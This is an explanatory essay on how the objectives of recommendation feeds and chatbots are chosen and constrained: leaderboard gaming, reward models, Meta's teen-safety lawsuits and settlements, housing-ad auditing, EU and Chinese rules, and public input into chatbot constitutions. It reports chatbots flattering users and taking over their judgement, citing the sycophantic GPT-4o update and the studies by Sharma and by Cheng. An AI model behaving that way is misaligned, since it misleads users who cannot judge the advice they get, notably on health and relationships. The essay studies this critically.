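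The site's operators replied to criticism of private testing by saying that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company can still try dozens of versions and release the one that scores best. New votes after the release would gradually correct for luck, but the company would still benefit from having picked the version that best suited the site's voters. In a more extreme case, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick model reached second place, possibly with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one the public could use.

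### What the companies say they want

AI companies do not describe approval as their goal. OpenAI's Model Spec rejects flattery, and a spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to flatter people or encourage reliance that is not in their genuine interest. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often use such documents to generate training data, so the documents can affect training directly. But they describe the intended behaviour, not how the parts of the reward are weighted or which metrics decide a launch.

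Return visits are probably a better sign of usefulness than time spent, because people can stay away from a product that wastes their time. But participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were also more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

In tests, chatbots have fallen short of these aims, though the gap may be narrowing. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but GPT-4o and others of its generation are no longer current. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

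Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, tested a reward model that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and scored the answers with the reward model. Selecting the highest-scoring answer did not much change how often the chatbot took over the user's judgement. The reward model's scores did not reflect the full bias in users' ratings, but using them to select answers did not correct the problem either.

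### Subscriptions, companions and advertising

There is a good argument that chatbots need not develop as social media did. A subscriber pays the same fee whether a task takes five minutes or three hours, and the longer conversation costs the company more in computing power. Business customers have even less reason to pay for flattery, since they want working code and accurate reports. They are also valuable, and Fortune (2025) described competition for them as one of the pressures on OpenAI when it declared a "code red" in December 2025. If training on user signals does little to improve science and reasoning, as the Journal reported of early versions of GPT-4o, a company that depends on businesses should put its effort elsewhere.

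The argument is strongest for work that the customer can check. Sharma and colleagues found that the risk of handing over too much judgement to a chatbot was concentrated in areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health, where people often cannot tell good advice from bad. A flattered subscriber may renew out of misplaced trust. OpenAI already had subscribers and business customers when it set its target for daily users in October 2025.

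Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, are the hardest case because the conversation is the product. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab cautions that this is only a correlation, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for psychological or social health.

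Advertising would weaken the argument further, because a company that sells adverts can earn more from a longer conversation. It might also gain by recommending an advertiser's product over a better one. OpenAI had been planning adverts in ChatGPT, but in December 2025 Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reported that the company had put them on hold while staff worked on improving the chatbot.

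## Changing an objective from outside the organisation

OpenAI paused its advertising plans for its own reasons and can resume them without asking anyone. If an owner chose a poor proxy by mistake, outsiders may only need to point out the mistake. But if the objective gives the owner what it wants and harms other people, outsiders have to give the owner a reason to change it.

Outsiders can intervene at several points. In the earlier example of a feed, a long comment earned 30 points, which put an attack on a political party at the top. Lawmakers could change the objective itself by banning that weight. A court could limit how long teenagers may scroll, which would change only the interface. Damages and fines make companies pay for harm. A platform could also let its users vote on the weights, which would give them a say in the objective. In the United States, legal pressure on social media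 companies has mostly affected the interface and what companies pay for harm.

### Putting a price on harm

In the earlier example based on Baker's model, each unit of a firm's first action earns the firm 1 and does 0.5 of harm to the public. The firm's second action helps only the public. Suppose the firm measures its own interest perfectly and courts make it pay for none, half or all of the harm.

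| Share of the harm the firm pays for | Firm's net gain per unit of the first action | Effort on the two actions | Effect on the public before compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Half | 0.75 | (0.75, 0) | −0.375 |
| All | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | −0.25 |

Making a firm pay for harm reduces the harmful action only if the amount depends on what the firm does next. A fixed sum for past harm does not change what the firm gains by continuing, although it warns the firm that more lawsuits may follow. Payments for harm never make the firm take up a helpful action, because courts do not reward companies for doing good.

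In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. Zuckerberg testified at the trial about his old targets for time spent. Meta alone took in $6 million in revenue about every 20 minutes in 2024. However, a thousand such verdicts would cost $6 billion, and the campaign group EPIC says individuals and school districts have thousands of similar lawsuits under way.

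New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, won much larger sums. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting the safety of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three more weeks of evidence without a jury. He ruled in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category more often used for smoke or polluted water. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but he allowed five years and reduced the sum because other platforms share the blame.

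Together, the two amounts come to about $4,800 for each of the 195,453 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 who used Instagram in March 2024. But the jury penalised Meta for what it had told people, not for what its feed maximised, so a company could avoid a second such penalty by disclosing more. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* describes a separate case in which a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay far more, also for false statements.

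On 26 August 2026, during a federal trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Scientific American puts the amount that does not depend on other companies at roughly $12.7 billion over ten years. This is about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.8% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Florida refused to join, and its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts", according to the Free Speech Center.

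These payments do not vary with how Meta ranks posts, so an extra hour of scrolling earns the company as much as before. Any change in the product has to come from the other terms of the settlement.

### How much proof a court needs

A court must estimate harm before it can put a price on it, and researchers disagree about how much social media damages teenagers' mental health. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for New Mexico, analysed a 2023 survey of the state's pupils and adjusted for other influences the survey recorded. He concluded that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider all the evidence together, including Meta's internal research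 and testimony from doctors and schools.

Ward's figure is more precise than a survey taken at one time can justify, because unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones. It covers every social media company and every feature, so it is little help in estimating the effect of Meta's ranking formula. But a civil court does not need scientific certainty, and waiting for it would leave teenagers exposed to the risk.

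Uncertainty is a better reason to choose modest, reversible measures than to do nothing. If late-night notifications turn out to be harmless, teenagers will have lost little by having them switched off. A $567 million payment is harder to justify on the same evidence.

Better evidence would help both sides. Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep its data library open to researchers and let university boards, not Meta, decide who qualifies. The August settlement will pay for a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. A randomised test of a different ranking objective would be more informative, but the judge did not order one, and only Meta could run it across its whole platform.

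### What the court terms change

The table compares the main terms that apply to teenagers. Those in the last column come from *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), which reports that the judge has approved the agreement.

| | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram combined | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day |
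| Notifications | Off from 10 pm to 7 am and during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from connected users | Off during school hours unless a parent changes this |
| Night-time access | No block | Blocked from midnight to 6 am by default |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden unless a parent agrees |
| Ranking of posts | No change | Teenagers can choose a chronological feed that is not personalised |
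| Duration | 5 years | 10 years |

None of these terms changes what the personalised feed maximises. The limit of 90 hours a month, an average of 180 minutes a day, does restrict the heaviest users, since the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there. But a teenager who scrolls for an hour a day will notice no difference, and the algorithm will still fill that hour with whatever she is most likely to react to. The company might even try harder to earn more from each permitted minute.

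A chronological feed helps only people who choose it and keep using it. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026), Larry Magid, an online safety campaigner who sits on two of Meta's advisory councils, says he tried one on Facebook, found it boring and went back to the algorithmic feed. He would rather have Meta give more weight to the friends and interests people choose, which would require changing the ranking formula.

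New Mexico asked for changes to Meta's algorithms. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could give them different goals. For instance, it could optimise for educational aims, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over a longer period. The court also saw an internal Meta presentation from 2023 that described the ranking of posts for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms".

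Biedscheid refused the request for three reasons. He called the proposed changes "vague and aspirational" and wanted requirements a court could measure. He thought they would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business, like putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution. He also concluded that they would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

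He had already ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim itself, because the claim was about the platforms' design, not particular posts. Meta can therefore owe money for the effects of a formula that the court would not rewrite. Torrez welcomed the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online (KANW, 2026).

The judge made one exception to his refusal to touch the algorithms, forbidding Meta to recommend the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who is not already connected to them. He found that the greatest danger of sexual exploitation came from Meta's suggestions of accounts to follow. In 2019 Meta's staff had found that 26% of the accounts recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse, belonged to teenagers. The system may still maximise engagement, but it must leave these accounts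 out of those adults' recommendations, just as the law in the earlier example kept good b from falling below 1. Unlike a duty to promote well-being, the rule is also easy to check, because it depends only on whether Meta recommended the account.

### Free expression and the problem of a single defendant

The First Amendment objection is serious, since a government that can choose a feed's weights can also use them to demote its critics' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court's majority reasoned that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange posts by their own standards. But it did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A platform that ranks posts by adding up predicted clicks expresses little opinion about them, so its ranking may deserve less protection than an editor's selection. Meta could reply that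 choosing how much a comment counts is itself an editorial decision.

Legislatures have started to test what they can require of platforms by law. A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving minors a feed personalised from their data unless a parent agrees. A federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025 but blocked the part that would have hidden like counts by default. Meta has since agreed in a settlement to hide like counts. Calvert reports criticism that the settlement contains changes the government could never have imposed by statute. Getting such changes through a settlement helps a state that wants quick results, but a settlement negotiated by lawyers gets much less public debate than a law.

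Biedscheid also worried that restricting only Meta could send its users to rivals that were not in court, so he did not restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, although he agreed that they contribute to problematic use. The states' settlement tries to avoid this problem. Meta will owe about $5.3 billion more only if Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks and each pay a similar amount. Critics quoted by Calvert call this "regulatory capture via litigation", because Meta would help to write rules for its competitors. But if the limits are good for teenagers, applying them to every platform would protect more teenagers.

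### Changing how housing adverts are delivered

An agreement with the US Justice Department in June 2022 required deeper changes to Meta's algorithms. A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses an eligible audience, and Meta's system decides who in that audience sees the advert, partly by predicting who will respond. The advert could therefore reach a lopsided group even if the landlord chose a balanced audience. The department alleged that Meta's targeting and delivery systems discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects.

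Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and gave up a tool for finding people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also built what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which works in a loop:

1. After enough people have seen a housing advert, the system compares their sex and estimated race with those of the eligible audience. Meta does not ask users for their race, so it estimates the totals for each group from surnames and home areas and adds random noise to protect privacy.
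2. It calculates the variance, the share of views that would have to go to a different group for the two audiences to match. If s is a group's share of the views and e its share of the eligible audience, the variance is ½ × Σ |s − e|.
3. If the variance is too high, the system adjusts the advert's bids in later auctions for space in people's feeds, then measures again.

If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and receive 58% of the views, the variance is 8%. Meta agreed that by the end of 2023 the variance would be at most 10% for 91.7% of the housing adverts covered when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by race. An outside firm, Guidehouse, was to check the results. The agreement was due to expire in June 2026, after which it would not oblige Meta to keep the system.

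Meta's system still looked for people likely to respond, but it now had to meet a second condition. The department could set this condition because the Fair Housing Act names the groups it protects and the audience the advertiser chose provides a standard for comparison. New Mexico had nothing comparable for teenagers' well-being. RealPage's settlement over rent-setting software also restricted the model's data but left the revenue objective in place.

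A company can meet a regulator's numerical target in unhelpful ways. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out weaknesses in the terms. Suppose that an advert has an eligible audience with equal numbers of men and women, and that 700 women and 300 men each see it once, a variance of 20%. Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing the advert to 400 fewer women, which would not help any men. It could also show the advert repeatedly to the same 300 men until men and women had equal numbers of views. Imana and colleagues tested real adverts and found that the system did reduce variance, but that advertisers paid more for each person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people.

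They also designed an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so replacing a poor metric with a better one may be the remedy. Finding that alternative required researchers who could test the system from outside. The New Mexico order has a similar weakness. Meta must raise its detection rate for new child abuse images by at least 5% over five years from a baseline that Meta itself reports. Meta could meet the target by flagging more innocent images, although the judge reduced that risk by requiring a person to review each report before it is sent.

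### Regulation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", without anyone having to sue. These risks include harm to minors, elections and mental well-being, and the reasonable steps that platforms must take to reduce them can include changing their recommendation algorithms. Platforms must also pay for yearly independent audits and offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta in 2024, the maximum fine would have been nearly $10 billion, far more than it will pay in any one year under the settlement with the states.

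The duty to reduce risk can apply to the objective itself, but the law does not specify what a feed should maximise. The company proposes a remedy, and the Commission decides whether it is sufficient. Officials therefore do not have to write a ranking formula, but there is considerable room for disagreement about which remedies are sufficient.

The rule on profiling is more specific, but companies can still weaken it through the interface. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one. It ordered Meta to make the choice easy for Dutch users to find and to keep their selection. The judgment did not change the profiled feed itself.

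In February 2026 the Commission went further and announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommendation system, which are largely the features that Biedscheid thought only lawmakers or governments could regulate. The Commission suggested that TikTok would need to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommendations. TikTok rejected the findings. A preliminary finding gives the company a chance to respond and does not impose any change.

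### When the state chooses the aim

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, show how extensively a state can regulate them. Companies may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They must let people switch off personalised recommendations, and they may not use personal data to charge some customers unfairly high prices. Delivery platforms must protect workers' rights when algorithms assign orders and set pay. Many critics of Western platforms want similar protections.

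The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", official terms for content that fits the Communist Party's line. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities. A user who wants to read criticism of the government now has a conflict of interest with the state instead of with the company. A company could follow the rules perfectly, and so have no proxy error from the state's point of view, while its feed still worked against its readers.

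Democratic governments also have interests of their own, as the Republican officials' complaints about Facebook's formula suggest. State attorneys general are mostly elected, and a large settlement brings them money and publicity. Their cases may still be right, but these interests are a reason to prefer rules that forbid a specific harm, such as recommending children's accounts to strangers. Such rules give officials far less control over opinion than rules that tell a platform which views to promote. Independent courts and published reasons for decisions also make abuse easier to challenge.

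### Asking the public to write the rules

AI companies have experimented with giving the public a direct say. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The group roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on them.

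About half of the ideas in the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each version. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models did about equally well at maths and language tasks and had similar political leanings.

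Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its products, although it later added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude 3's constitution. Its staff had also removed some of the proposed rules, merged others and decided how to turn the rest into training data, so the company kept considerable control over the outcome.

OpenAI published a similar exercise in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from 19 countries compared possible answers to difficult requests and explained their preferences. Their views mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the document in some places where they differed. It did not adopt everything they favoured. For example, it declined to let its models produce political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of mass persuasion.

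Both exercises were about written rules for a model's behaviour. Neither covered how much weight training should give to thumbs-up clicks, or whether ChatGPT's managers should aim for 5% more daily users. The Model Spec's line against flattery did not prevent the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The public has limited influence over what a company optimises if it can edit the rules but not the metrics used to decide a launch.

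Another problem with open votes is that few people take part. In December 2012, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies, including whether to abolish such votes. About 88% of voters opposed the changes, but fewer than 700,000 people voted. The result would have been binding only if 30% of users, or about 300 million people, had taken part, so Facebook ended the votes anyway.

A random sample avoids this problem. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points, however large the population is. The organisers can also give participants information and time to discuss it. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University did this with about 1,500 people from four countries, who read briefing materials and questioned experts before giving their views on chatbots. But even informed participants have only as much power as the company gives them, and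 a company that pays for the exercise usually also chooses the questions.

### Who may set an objective

An owner has a fair claim to choose the objective of its own product, because it suffers if the product fails and usually knows the system best. The claim is weaker when the harm falls on people who never agreed to it. For example, a New Mexico assistant principal who spends her day dealing with fights that started on Instagram cannot protect her school by deleting her own account.

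Courts can speak for such people, but a judge hears about one company at a time and must apply existing law. Biedscheid accepted that limit when he left infinite scroll to the legislature. Regulators can cover a whole industry, though they may know less than the companies and may serve the government in power. Citizens' panels can show what informed people would accept, but their members are unelected. None of these bodies seems well placed to choose a complete ranking formula.

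The housing agreement suggests a way to divide the work, with elected lawmakers choosing whose interests count and the company designing its own system. In 1968 Congress banned landlords from discriminating by race, and in 1974 it added sex. Almost fifty years later, Meta's engineers worked out how to apply those decisions to an advertising auction, with an outside firm responsible for checking their figures. The same division would be possible for teenagers' feeds, but lawmakers would first have to say which harms they want platforms to reduce and how to measure them.
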